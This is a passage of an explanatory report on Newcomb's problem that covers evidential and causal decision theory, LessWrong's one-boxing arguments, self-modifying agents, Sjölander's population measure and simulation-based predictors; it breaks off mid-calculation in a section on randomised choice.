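# Newcomb's problem in the rationalist literature: simulated choosers, timeless decision theory and its successors

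## Newcomb's problem and its two standard answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. A reliable predictor forecasts whether someone will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly, and then the person chooses. Two familiar principles of rational choice lead to opposite answers, and philosophers have argued about which to follow since 1969. The problem later became a frequent topic on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. There Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others argued for taking one box and developed new decision theories to explain why.

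### The set-up and where it came from

A chooser faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor, whom LessWrong writers usually call Omega, forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The chooser knows these rules and that the predictor has rarely been wrong.

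| | Opaque box full (forecast: one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb himself would take only the one box, because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being; Gregory Benford had worked with him. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of the problem through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick's 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" started the debate among philosophers, and Martin Gardner introduced the problem to a much larger audience in his July 1973 *Scientific American*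 column. So many readers wrote in that Gardner gave most of his March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick's reply. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, 5 recommended some form of cheating, and 17 rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory.

Extra stipulations rule out some easy ways around the problem. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to decide by a coin toss or some other random event. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, which states the puzzle for LessWrong-type readers, adds that the $1,000 box burns up if the chooser leaves it behind, and that Omega never plays twice with the same person. The ban on repeat play matters because one-boxing in one game could otherwise lead to a better forecast in the next, which would remove most of the disagreement.

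The case for one box is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen the chooser's decision, so one-boxing almost certainly brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing almost certainly brings $1,000. The case for two boxes rests on dominance, the principle that if one act does better than another in every possible state of the world, the chooser should take it. The million is either already in the box or not, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way. Slate illustrates this with a version in which the boxes have glass backs and the chooser's wife sits behind them. She can see what is inside, and whatever she sees, she wants her husband to take both.

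Dominance depends on how one draws the columns, though. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, redraw the table for the same problem, with the same four sums, using the columns "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act does better in both columns. A natural rule is to trust dominance only when the probability of each column does not depend on the act. But "depend" can mean that the act is evidence about the column or that the act causes it, and the two standard decision theories disagree about which meaning matters.

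### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. For each act *a*, the agent takes every possible state *s* of the world, weights the payoff by the probability of *s* given that the agent does *a*, and adds up:

EDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Here the states *s* are the ways things might stand outside the act's causal influence, and their probabilities stay the same from one act to the next:

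CDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Let R be the probability that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice the agent makes, and suppose that the agent values each extra dollar equally. EDT then gives:

- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when R exceeds 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated this cutoff themselves and thought no puzzle remained.

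| Accuracy R | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

So the predictor need only do slightly better than a coin. But R has to hold for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, and a good overall score does not guarantee that. Slate points out that an ordinary being could have scored above 70 percent with *Scientific American*'s readers by always forecasting one box. Such a being fills the opaque box every time, and an EDT agent who knew this would take both boxes for $1,001,000. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the probability that the opaque box is full is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by more than 0.001 (the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000). An accuracy of 0.5005 for both kinds of chooser makes the difference exactly 0.001.

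For CDT, let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full. The choice cannot affect the contents, so *p* is the same in both lines:

- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing at every value of *p*. At *p* = 0.01, one-boxing yields $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000; at *p* = 0.99, they yield $990,000 and $991,000. The comparison does not use R. A CDT agent who notices that it is leaning towards two boxes may well lower its estimate of *p*, but the gap stays at $1,000. As Nozick told Gardner's readers, people who accept the dominance argument expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor.

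*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* sets out a distinction made by the philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, between an act's "auspiciousness", its value as news, and its "efficacy", its value as something to choose. A causal decision theorist can be delighted to learn that she one-boxed, because she is almost certainly rich, and still hold that efficacy alone should determine what she does. EDT does not use this distinction. Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its classic form, thought that an agent deciding between two acts creates the news, so asking which act it prefers as news is the same as asking which it prefers as an act.

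Few people seem to follow either formula consistently. Nozick observed, in Slate's account, that even resolute two-boxers take one box if the small prize drops to $1, and that nearly all one-boxers take both if it rises to $900,000. A strict CDT agent would take both boxes even for the extra dollar. For a strict EDT agent, a $900,000 prize raises the predictor accuracy needed to justify one-boxing from 0.5005 to 0.95. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, it should therefore still take one box, for an expected $990,000 against $910,000, though a risk-averse agent might reasonably take both. Nozick concluded that nobody is wholly confident in either argument, and by the 1990s he held that both deserve some weight.

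### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph makes the disagreement easier to see. Each relevant fact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to cause the second. For Newcomb's problem, the graph might start with the chooser's character before the forecast. One chain of arrows runs from character to forecast to the contents of the opaque box to the payout. Another runs from character to choice to payout. No arrow runs from the choice to the contents, so the two are correlated only because the chooser's character helps to cause both.

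To work out what follows if the chooser takes one box, one can treat the choice as an observation or as an intervention. Observing a node means learning its value and updating beliefs about everything connected to it, including its causes. To intervene on a node, one sets its value from outside, erases the arrows that lead into it, leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, and follows only the arrows that lead out. For example, a falling barometer needle is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

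Suppose that half of all choosers have a one-boxing character, that everyone acts in character, and that the predictor reads character correctly 99 percent of the time. Before any choice, the chance of a full box is 0.5. Observing that someone one-boxes raises it to 0.99, because the choice reveals the character the predictor read. Intervening to set the choice leaves it at 0.5, because the choice then no longer depends on character. EDT uses the probabilities given the observed choice, so it compares an expected $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. CDT uses the probability under intervention, so it compares $500,000 with $501,000.

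All this depends on which node the agent treats itself as setting. If it intervenes on its character instead of its choice, the forecast and the box's contents change too, because both are causally downstream of character, and the chance of a full box is 0.99 again. In timeless and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and his collaborators later developed, the agent still sets a node, but the node is the output of a computation and not the physical act.

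Wolpert and Benford argue that the paradox arises because the problem doesn't specify how the choice *y* and the forecast *g* depend on each other. The joint distribution of the two can be split up in two ways. In one, the chooser sets P(*y*) and the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), and taking one box is best. In the other, the predictor sets P(*g*) and the chooser sets P(*y* | *g*) to any distribution that doesn't depend on *g*, and taking both boxes is best. Wolpert and Benford prove that the predictor cannot be free to set P(*g* | *y*) while the chooser is free to set P(*y* | *g*). If the chooser can take both boxes three-quarters of the time whatever the forecast was, no forecast can match the choice every time. They conclude that each answer is correct for its own game, and that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox.

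The incompatibility is real, but it may not dissolve the problem. Their two variables leave out whatever lies behind both the choice and the forecast, namely the chooser's character. Once character is included, a single graph describes the whole case. An evidentialist and a causalist can agree on every arrow and probability in that graph and still disagree about which calculation should guide the choice.

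### Three variants

In the **transparent Newcomb problem**, the chooser sees the contents of both boxes before choosing. In the usual version, the predictor fills the large box if it expects the chooser to take only that box on seeing it full. Here CDT and EDT both recommend two-boxing. Once the chooser has seen the million, its probability is 1 whichever act follows, so leaving the $1,000 behind is no longer evidence of a larger payoff. Schmidtz and Wright agree. If they could not rule out that their choice influences the forecast, they would take only the opaque box, but they would switch to both boxes if it became transparent.

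The **smoking lesion** is a version of Newcomb's problem with a biological cause in place of the predictor. Smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion (a defective gene, in Schmidtz and Wright's telling) causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The agent enjoys smoking but cares far more about staying healthy, so the payoffs have the same structure as Newcomb's, with health in place of the million and the pleasure of smoking in place of the $1,000. Under CDT, the agent should smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. Under the standard reading of EDT, the agent should abstain, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Some defenders of EDT dispute this reading, arguing that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing further from smoking. Nozick described a similar case, in which a man avoids an academic career because a taste for scholarship would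 suggest that he has inherited a fatal disease from one of two possible fathers. Nozick called that reasoning "perfectly wild".

The **Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy** has the same four payoffs as Newcomb's problem but no predictor. Two players in separate rooms each choose between giving the other $1,000,000 (cooperating) and keeping $1,000 for themselves (defecting), and each cares only about their own money. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Unlike players in the ordinary dilemma, who may reason differently, these two are identical deterministic programs with identical inputs, so they always choose alike. CDT recommends defecting, because neither player's choice causes the other's. EDT recommends cooperating, because one player's cooperation is conclusive evidence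 that the copy cooperates too.

### How opinion divides

Nozick wrote in 1969 that people split almost evenly, and that nearly everyone found their own answer obvious. Professional philosophers are still split, though more favour two boxes than one. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed them in 2020. Its *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,071 people who answered, 39.0 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 percent accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8 percent gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data, finds a stronger preference among decision theorists, with 73 percent for two boxes and 21 percent for one, though that group numbered only 48.

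People outside philosophy have mostly chosen one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier counts of one-boxers: 483 of 652 responses to Gardner's column, all but two of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment, and 65 percent of 40 participants in a 1992 experiment that made the predictor a computer program so that backward causation would be less tempting. In the paper's own first study, a majority again chose one box. Its second study did more to rule out the idea that the choice changes the earlier forecast, and most participants took both boxes. Some of the popular support for one-boxing therefore probably came from people who suspected a causal link that the problem rules out. The two-boxers in these studies did not reason quite as Joyce does either, since they did not distinguish the choice they would like to learn they had made from the choice they would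 make.

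## By what standard a choice is judged

Two-boxers expect to leave with less money than one-boxers, but most do not think this makes their choice wrong. Whether they are right depends on what choosing well means. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that it means ending up with more of what one wants, and most of the decision theories that came out of LessWrong start from that standard.

### Winning as the standard

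In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) put one demand ahead of all others: "Rational agents should WIN." To win is to get more of whatever the agent values, which can include other people's happiness. A method of reasoning is a tool for winning, and its users should replace it if it regularly leaves them worse off than some alternative would, purely because of the decisions it produces. Yudkowsky applied this test to Bayesian reasoning, which he favored, and wrote that it should be discarded if it failed.

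In Yudkowsky's telling, Omega has been right on all 100 occasions observed so far. A causal decision theorist starts from an account of the reasonable choice, applies it, and leaves with $1,000. Yudkowsky wanted to start instead with the agents who leave with the most money and build the account of reasonableness from them. He thought an agent could simply take one box, without believing that the choice retroactively fills it.

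He also asked two-boxers to imagine prizes they could not bear to lose. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a deflector that works 10 percent of the time, and the opaque box may hold one that always works. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a one-boxer has a 99 percent chance of saving the Earth and a two-boxer has a chance of about 11 percent. The example is persuasive, but taking both boxes helps here only if the opaque box is empty, whereas in the original problem it pays an extra $1,000 either way.

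Yudkowsky conceded that he had no conclusive case against CDT. Such a case would require a rival theory that recommends one-boxing without leading to absurd conclusions in other decision problems. He said he had worked out such a theory, but that writing it up would fill a small book.

### The reply that two-boxers never had the chance

David Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed CDT, answered the taunt that one-boxers end up richer in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981). He argued that the two-boxers had no million in front of them when they chose, so $1,000 was the most they could get. In his view, the one-boxers are rich because the predictor set the million aside for people it expected to choose irrationally.

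James Joyce gave the same reply in 1999 through two characters, Rachel and Irene. Rachel took the extra $1,000, while Irene refused it and is rich. Rachel says she is the type who takes the money and the predictor knew this, so taking the $1,000 was the best she could do. She admits that she would have been better off as Irene's type. But this is a wish for Irene's options, and she still thinks Irene should have taken the $1,000.

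Suppose that 500 one-boxers and 500 two-boxers have played against a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time about each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 495 people get $1,000,000 | 5 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| 500 two-boxers | 5 people get $1,001,000 | 495 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky compares all one-boxers with all two-boxers, and the one-boxers are $979,000 ahead on average. Lewis and Joyce compare only people who faced the same box contents, because those people had the same options, and among them the two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. The five richest people in the group are two-boxers whom the predictor wrongly expected to take one box.

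Yudkowsky thinks the column comparison obscures the dispute because it sorts people by the contents of the box, and so by their predicted choice, when their choice is what it should test. He likens this to saying that people who don't jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who do. His definition of rationality includes never envying another person's mere choice. His advice to Rachel is "Just do the act you envy," since she could have chosen as Irene did.

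Rachel can answer that if she had refused the $1,000 with her own box in front of her, she would almost certainly have left with nothing. She envies Irene's choice only together with the forecast that came before it. A very accurate predictor makes the two hard to separate in practice, since almost everyone who makes Irene's choice was also predicted to make it. Yudkowsky and Joyce disagree about whether the choice and the forecast count as one thing or two.

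One scene in the satirical dialogue *Newcomb University* mocks the causal theorist's defence. Causey, an expert on avoiding electric shocks, puts fingers into a special kind of outlet and gets shocked. Children, animals and first-year students leave the outlets alone and stay safe, and Causey considers most of them irrational for doing so.

### Whether the test is fair

Yudkowsky also rejected the charge that Omega rewards irrationality. He could imagine a being that pays only people with a certain gene, or only people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order. Losing to such a being would not show whether someone chooses well. But Omega pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they arrive at that decision.

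This answers the complaint that Omega singles out causal decision theorists. It is a weaker reply to Lewis, because the payout depends on a predicted choice and the two-boxer controls only the actual one. A comment under *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a 2013 LessWrong post, addresses this by matching each theory to the class of problems on which it does best. Causal decision theory (CDT) does best where payoffs depend only on the agent's physical act. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also covers payoffs that depend on what kind of decision the agent's algorithm makes in the situation it actually meets. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory also covers payoffs that depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. Newcomb's problem is outside CDT's class and inside the other two. Calling it a fair test therefore assumes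 that a good theory should do well when others can predict the decisions it recommends.

The class of problems has to be limited somehow, because no theory can do best on every problem. Another commenter imagined an Omega that first gives the agent an unrelated test. If the agent acts as the supposedly best theory recommends, Omega then offers it a choice of $1 or $2, and otherwise it offers a choice of $1 or $100. Agents that follow the theory therefore end up with less money, even though this Omega never reads anyone's source code. A natural fix is to require that the payoff depend only on what the agent does in the problem at hand.

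Wealth can count against one-boxers too. In *Poor one-boxers*, an agent faces a small Newcomb problem every day and also receives an ordinary payment of $100 or $1,000. Today's choice affects tomorrow's payment, but the agent already knows today's payment and doesn't care about tomorrow. An EDT agent takes one box and on most days has $200 to spend. A CDT agent takes both and on most days has $1,010. The two-boxers can then ask the one-boxers why they aren't rich, and the EDT agent has to answer much as Rachel did, by saying that today's payment was already fixed. An evidentialist can still reply that today's choice is no evidence about today's ordinary payment, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice is strong evidence about the million. But that reply defends EDT's way of weighing acts, and no longer rests on the bare fact that one group is richer.

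### Acts, dispositions, policies and theories

Much of this disagreement comes from judging different things. At least four are in play.

| What is judged | What varies in the comparison | What does best in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| An act, by its effects | The choice, with the boxes as they are | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| A disposition | The chooser's settled tendency at the time of the forecast | One-boxing |
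| A policy | The act for each thing the chooser might observe | One-boxing |
| A theory enforced on a population | The decision theory that everyone follows | Depends on whether the forecast responds to the theory |

Joyce can agree with Yudkowsky about dispositions and disagree about acts, as Rachel does. A person with a one-boxing disposition might still take both boxes at the last moment, and would then probably collect $1,001,000. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person can't plan on this, because a rational person's mental states fit together over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs its follow-through to be effective, and taking one box is the follow-through of having intended to. The argument suits a chooser who formed the intention before the predictor made its forecast, but it seems weaker for someone who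 first hears of the game when the boxes are already on the table and so has no earlier intention to carry through.

A disposition is a trait of a particular agent at a particular time, whereas a policy is a rule that one can evaluate without asking how any agent came to follow it. The transparent Newcomb problem shows why the rule has to cover every observation. Against a perfect predictor, the policy of taking both boxes whatever one sees yields $1,000, and the policy of leaving the $1,000 on seeing the million yields $1,000,000. Yet someone already looking at the million would get $1,000 more by taking both. Anyone who judges policies therefore has to accept that the best policy can require an act that looks worse at the moment of choice.

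### Agents that rewrite themselves

Causal decision theorists judge acts by their effects, and changing one's own disposition is an act. They generally agree that someone who can bind themselves to one-boxing before Omega examines them should do so, because the commitment helps cause Omega to fill the box. Most people have no reliable way to bind themselves, but a program that can edit its own source code does. Yudkowsky, who worked on self-modifying AI, concluded that a two-boxing AI that expected to meet Omega would modify itself to one-box.

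Suppose that on Monday a CDT agent learns that Omega will scan its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Friday. The scan correctly predicts the agent's choice 99 percent of the time. If the agent keeps its present code, it will take both boxes on Friday, for an expected $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take one box, the expected payoff is $990,000. Rewriting before the scan affects what the scan will find, so CDT recommends it at any cost below $979,000.

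Now suppose that a second Omega scanned the agent on Sunday and will also offer boxes on Friday. Nothing the agent does on Monday can change what that scan found. Whatever the chance that the second Omega's box is full, committing to leave its $1,000 behind would cost the agent $1,000. So the CDT agent rewrites itself on Monday to take one box if the predictor gathered its evidence after the rewrite, and both boxes if it gathered the evidence earlier. On Friday the agent will play the two games differently, even if they look alike apart from the date of the scan.

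On Sunday, a good predictor could work out that the agent would rewrite itself on Monday and that the new code would take both boxes from anyone who had scanned the agent before the rewrite. The agent would therefore probably leave Friday's games with $1,001,000, while an agent that had always been a one-boxer would probably leave with $2,000,000. The rewritten agent no longer follows CDT in every game, but it still treats every forecast made before the rewrite as CDT does.

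None of this makes CDT inconsistent. Rewriting the code and taking the boxes are separate acts with separate effects, and a causal decision theorist can hold that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational. The result is more awkward for an AI designer, who would be installing a theory that the AI replaces at the first opportunity. The date of the replacement would go on affecting the AI's choices for reasons unrelated to the available payoffs. An agent that doesn't know which Newcomb-like problems it will meet also can't write a separate patch for each, so it would need a disposition that does well on such problems in general. The theory that Yudkowsky said he had worked out was meant to specify one.

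### A theory enforced on a whole population

Writers on both sides often claim that one decision theory performs better than another without defining performance. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow a given theory *d*, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give the highest average utility. He proposes measuring performance as E(U(*d*)), where U(*d*) is the utility a person would have if an outside intervention set their decision theory to *d*.

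Sjölander represents each agent by the full set of background factors, ε, that determine what it does and what happens to it. CDT and EDT, as he defines them, use averages over the population. He suggests that agents should care about their own case and proposes personal decision theory (PDT), which tells an agent with subjective model *m* to choose the act *a* that maximises

E(U(*a*, ε) | ε; *m*)

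PDT judges an act *a* by the utility the agent would expect for itself, given its own background factors, if something set its act to *a*. Suppose smoking would be good for 60 percent of people and bad for the other 40 percent, with utility 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. If everyone follows CDT with correct beliefs about the averages, everyone smokes, and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT with correct beliefs about themselves, only those who would benefit smoke, and the average is 1.

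Sjölander proves that no theory beats PDT on his measure if the agents' models are correct and the theory affects utility only through the act it leads to. The first condition is demanding, since real people rarely know their own case that well. Newcomb's problem can violate the second, because a predictor may detect which theory someone follows and fill the box accordingly.

For Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. CDT and PDT both lead to two-boxing, and EDT leads to one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises when the policy-maker imposes CDT in place of EDT. Imposing CDT gains *x* per person and loses Δ × *z*, so CDT does better when

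Δ < *x*/*z*

With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001. A predictor that relies only on age, sex and education, which the theory doesn't change, has a Δ of 0. If half the boxes are full, a CDT population averages $501,000 and an EDT population $500,000. A predictor that picks up the theory's effects on body language or brain activity might forecast two-boxing for 99 percent of the CDT population and 1 percent of the EDT population. Then Δ is 0.98, and the CDT population averages $11,000 and the EDT population $990,000. EDT's threshold for one-boxing is also 0.001, but it applies to the correlation between choice and forecast, whereas the threshold here applies to how much the forecast changes when someone changes the theory.

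Sjölander reads the standard problem as one in which the theory can influence the forecast. A reliable predictor then usually favours one-boxing, as Yudkowsky said. The other case, in which the theory cannot influence the forecast, is a little unfair to EDT. Its followers one-box because of a correlation between choice and forecast that Sjölander takes from the original, mixed population. Once everyone follows EDT, everyone one-boxes, and the correlation disappears because choices no longer vary. EDT agents who knew that everyone followed EDT might reason differently.

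The measure also can't distinguish between theories that recommend the same act, because Sjölander assumes that they lead to the same forecasts, so every theory that always one-boxes gets EDT's score. Theories that randomise can do slightly better. If someone who takes both boxes with probability *p* is forecast to do so with probability only *p*², the best value of *p* is 0.0005, which gains 25 cents on average over always taking one box. Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises eliminates this gain.

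A causal decision theorist can accept all of these calculations, because they apply to a policy-maker deciding what to teach, not to a person deciding whether to take one box or both.

### What LessWrong readers choose

LessWrong readers mostly side with Yudkowsky. In the site's 2012 survey, as reported in the 2013 post, 726 respondents (61.4 percent) chose one box and 78 (6.6 percent) chose both, so 90 percent of those who picked a side were one-boxers. The rest were unsure, did not understand the question or gave no answer. In a separate poll for the post, 77 percent of respondents were at least 80 percent confident in one-boxing, and a majority were at least 99 percent confident.

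Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find in *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*. According to a reader's summary on LessWrong, two of the polls were LessWrong's own annual surveys, and both showed a very large majority for one box. The other polls mostly showed the usual split between philosophers and everyone else, and the largest samples were the most evenly divided between one box and two.

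One possible reason for LessWrong's result is hedging. Someone unsure which decision theory is correct stands to lose about $1,000 by wrongly taking one box and about $999,000 by wrongly taking both, so even a 1 percent credence that one-boxing is correct would favour it. This reasoning treats dollars as comparable across the two theories, which a convinced causal decision theorist need not accept. The confidence poll was meant as a weak test of the hedging explanation, but it can't settle the matter, since someone who one-boxes as a hedge may be very confident that hedging is worthwhile.

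Exposure is another likely reason, since many readers first met the problem through Yudkowsky, and nearly every post on the site argued for one-boxing or assumed it. People who already found his way of thinking natural may also have been more likely to stay. The surveys can't separate these influences, and the size of the majority is weak evidence that one-boxing is right.

Joyce defends two-boxing while accepting that Omega can predict the choice. He grants that a causal decision theorist would want to become a one-boxer beforehand, which would make no sense if he doubted the predictor. Some readers suspected that two-boxers believe they can fool Omega, and that may be true of some casual respondents.

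### A short history of the discussion

- 2005: Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, suggests on his blog that an accurate predictor would have to simulate the chooser.
- 2006: Gary Drescher defends one-boxing in *Good and Real*, a book about choice in a deterministic world.
- 2008: Yudkowsky publishes "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality".
- 2009: Vladimir Nesov poses the counterfactual mugging, a related problem about paying up after a lost coin toss, and Wei Dai proposes updateless decision theory.
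- 2010: Yudkowsky sets out timeless decision theory in a long paper.
- 2010 to 2020: Stuart Armstrong writes on predictors, copies and anthropic decision theory, and in 2020 on agents that learn from repeated play.
- 2010 onward: Andrew Critch describes a Newcomb-like choice in a relationship and later studies cooperation between programs that can read each other's code.
- 2017: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present functional decision theory.
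- 2019: The philosopher William MacAskill publishes a critique of functional decision theory on LessWrong.
- 2020: Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.
- 2021: Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a Dutch book against CDT, a series of deals that a CDT agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.
- 2026: Sjölander proposes the population measure and personal decision theory.

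## When the predictor simulates the chooser

So far this report has described little more about the predictor than its accuracy. How it makes its prediction also matters, because some methods might allow the chooser to cause what goes into the box. Several writers have argued that a sufficiently accurate predictor would have to simulate the chooser, and that anyone who might be the simulation should take one box, even under causal decision theory.

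### How Omega might do it

The LessWrong user cousin_it (2009), in *Formalizing Newcomb's*, argued that the paradox disappears once someone specifies how Omega works, and went through four mechanisms.

| How Omega makes the forecast | What cousin_it concludes |
|---|---|
| It reads the choice from the future through a time loop | The choice causes the contents, so take one box |
| It simulates the chooser's decision algorithm | The algorithm can't tell whether it is running inside Omega, so take one box |
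| It scans the chooser's brain and works out the choice without simulating it | The chooser could build the same scanner and defy the forecast, which is a contradiction |
| It does the same, but the universe has room for only one Omega | Nobody can model such a being mathematically, so there is nothing to discuss |

Paul Crowley, a commenter, added a fifth mechanism, in which Omega cheats by filling the box after the choice, through a conjuring trick or some unknown power. Here too the choice causes the contents, so the chooser should take one box. Crowley thought that people who met something like Omega would settle on this explanation. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* reached a similar view after comparing explanations for 100 correct forecasts in a row. This reader thought that an alien that could read anyone's mind and a run of luck were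 both very unlikely, so sleight of hand was the best guess.

According to cousin_it, the scanner case is impossible. A chooser could build a copy of Omega's scanner, scan herself and make the opposite choice to the one it predicts, so the forecast would always be wrong. Omega could forbid such devices, but cousin_it thought this would limit how rational the chooser may be. The trick doesn't work against an Omega that simulates people, because the chooser would have to simulate Omega simulating her, including her own simulation of Omega, and the calculation would never end.

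This argument proves less than cousin_it wanted, because a scanner that can't be right about someone who owns a copy of it and is determined to defy it could still be right about nearly everyone else. Another commenter pointed out that a scanner with 99.9999999 percent accuracy would pose the same problem as a perfect one. Yudkowsky commented that he had assumed a scanner, and that one for humans need not be very difficult to build because people are so attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem. cousin_it admitted that the list of mechanisms might be incomplete. Without knowing the mechanism, cousin_it would give most weight to the time loop and the simulation, and take one box.

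### Aaronson's argument

The simulation idea predated 2009, as cousin_it acknowledged. Scott Aaronson set it out in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. He had once thought that Newcomb's problem was contradictory, since a chooser with free will and a perfect predictor could not both exist. By the time of the post, he wanted a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past.

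Aaronson began by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He admitted that this looks circular, but it implies that if something outside you could predict your behaviour as well as you could, it would count as another copy of you, much as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

Aaronson then argued that nobody could reliably predict this one choice without being able to predict everything else about you. While deciding, you might remember a counsellor called Andrew and a forbidden candy bar at a summer camp called Camp Kirkville. You might then count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that knew nothing about the camp would miss this. You could have used any other memory in the same way, so the predictor has to know them all. Aaronson called the task "you-complete",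 by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. A fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and likewise anyone who could predict your choice of boxes could predict the rest of your behaviour.

On Aaronson's definition, the predictor must therefore be running a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of you. You then can't know whether you are the original or the copy. Pinching yourself won't help, because the simulated person does the same and feels equally sure of being the original. If you are the copy, your choice decides whether the million goes into the opaque box, so you should take only that box.

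If the predictor runs the simulation on Monday, the simulated chooser chooses between two boxes, and the predictor fills the real box to match. On Tuesday the real chooser sees the same two boxes, reasons the same way and makes the same decision. Monday's choice affects the contents of the real box, but Tuesday's comes too late to affect them. A chooser who can't tell which of the two choices is hers therefore can't rule out that she is affecting the contents. This means a causal decision theorist could take one box without giving up her theory, by changing only her beliefs about where she is. Whether she should depends on how likely she is to be the simulation, and on whether a simulated chooser would care about the real one's money.

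One of Aaronson's readers suggested that the chooser take one box in the simulation and both in reality. Aaronson answered that the real chooser will do whatever the simulated one did. The plan would work only if the two acted differently, which they could do only if they saw different things.

Even a visible difference between the real and simulated choosers may not help. JGWeissman, a commenter on cousin_it's post, imagined an Omega that tosses a coin, shows the real chooser the result and shows the simulated chooser the opposite. Suppose a chooser takes one box on seeing heads and both on seeing tails. If the coin landed tails, the simulated chooser saw heads and took one box, so the real chooser takes both and gets $1,001,000. If it landed heads, the simulated chooser saw tails and took both, so the real chooser takes one empty box and gets nothing. The average is $500,500, compared with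 $1,000,000 for always taking one box. With a biased coin, the strategy beats one-boxing only if the chance of tails is above 1,000 in 1,001, so that a chooser who sees tails can be almost certain that she is the real one.

### Deciding by a coin toss

Aaronson also considered a chooser who tries to defeat the predictor by leaving the decision to chance. Nozick's rule against randomising excludes this, but Aaronson's calculation suggests the rule is unnecessary. In his calculation, the chooser takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor knows *p* but not the outcome. The predictor puts the million in the box with the same probability *p*.

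| Opaque box | Chooser takes | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One box | *p*² | $1,000,000 |
| Full | Both boxes | *p*(1 − *p*) | $1,001,000 |
| Empty | One box | *p*(1 − *p*) | $0 |
| Empty | Both boxes | (1 − *p*)² | $1,000 |

The expected payoff is 1,000,000*p*² + 1,001,000*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)², and the squared terms cancel to leave

1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

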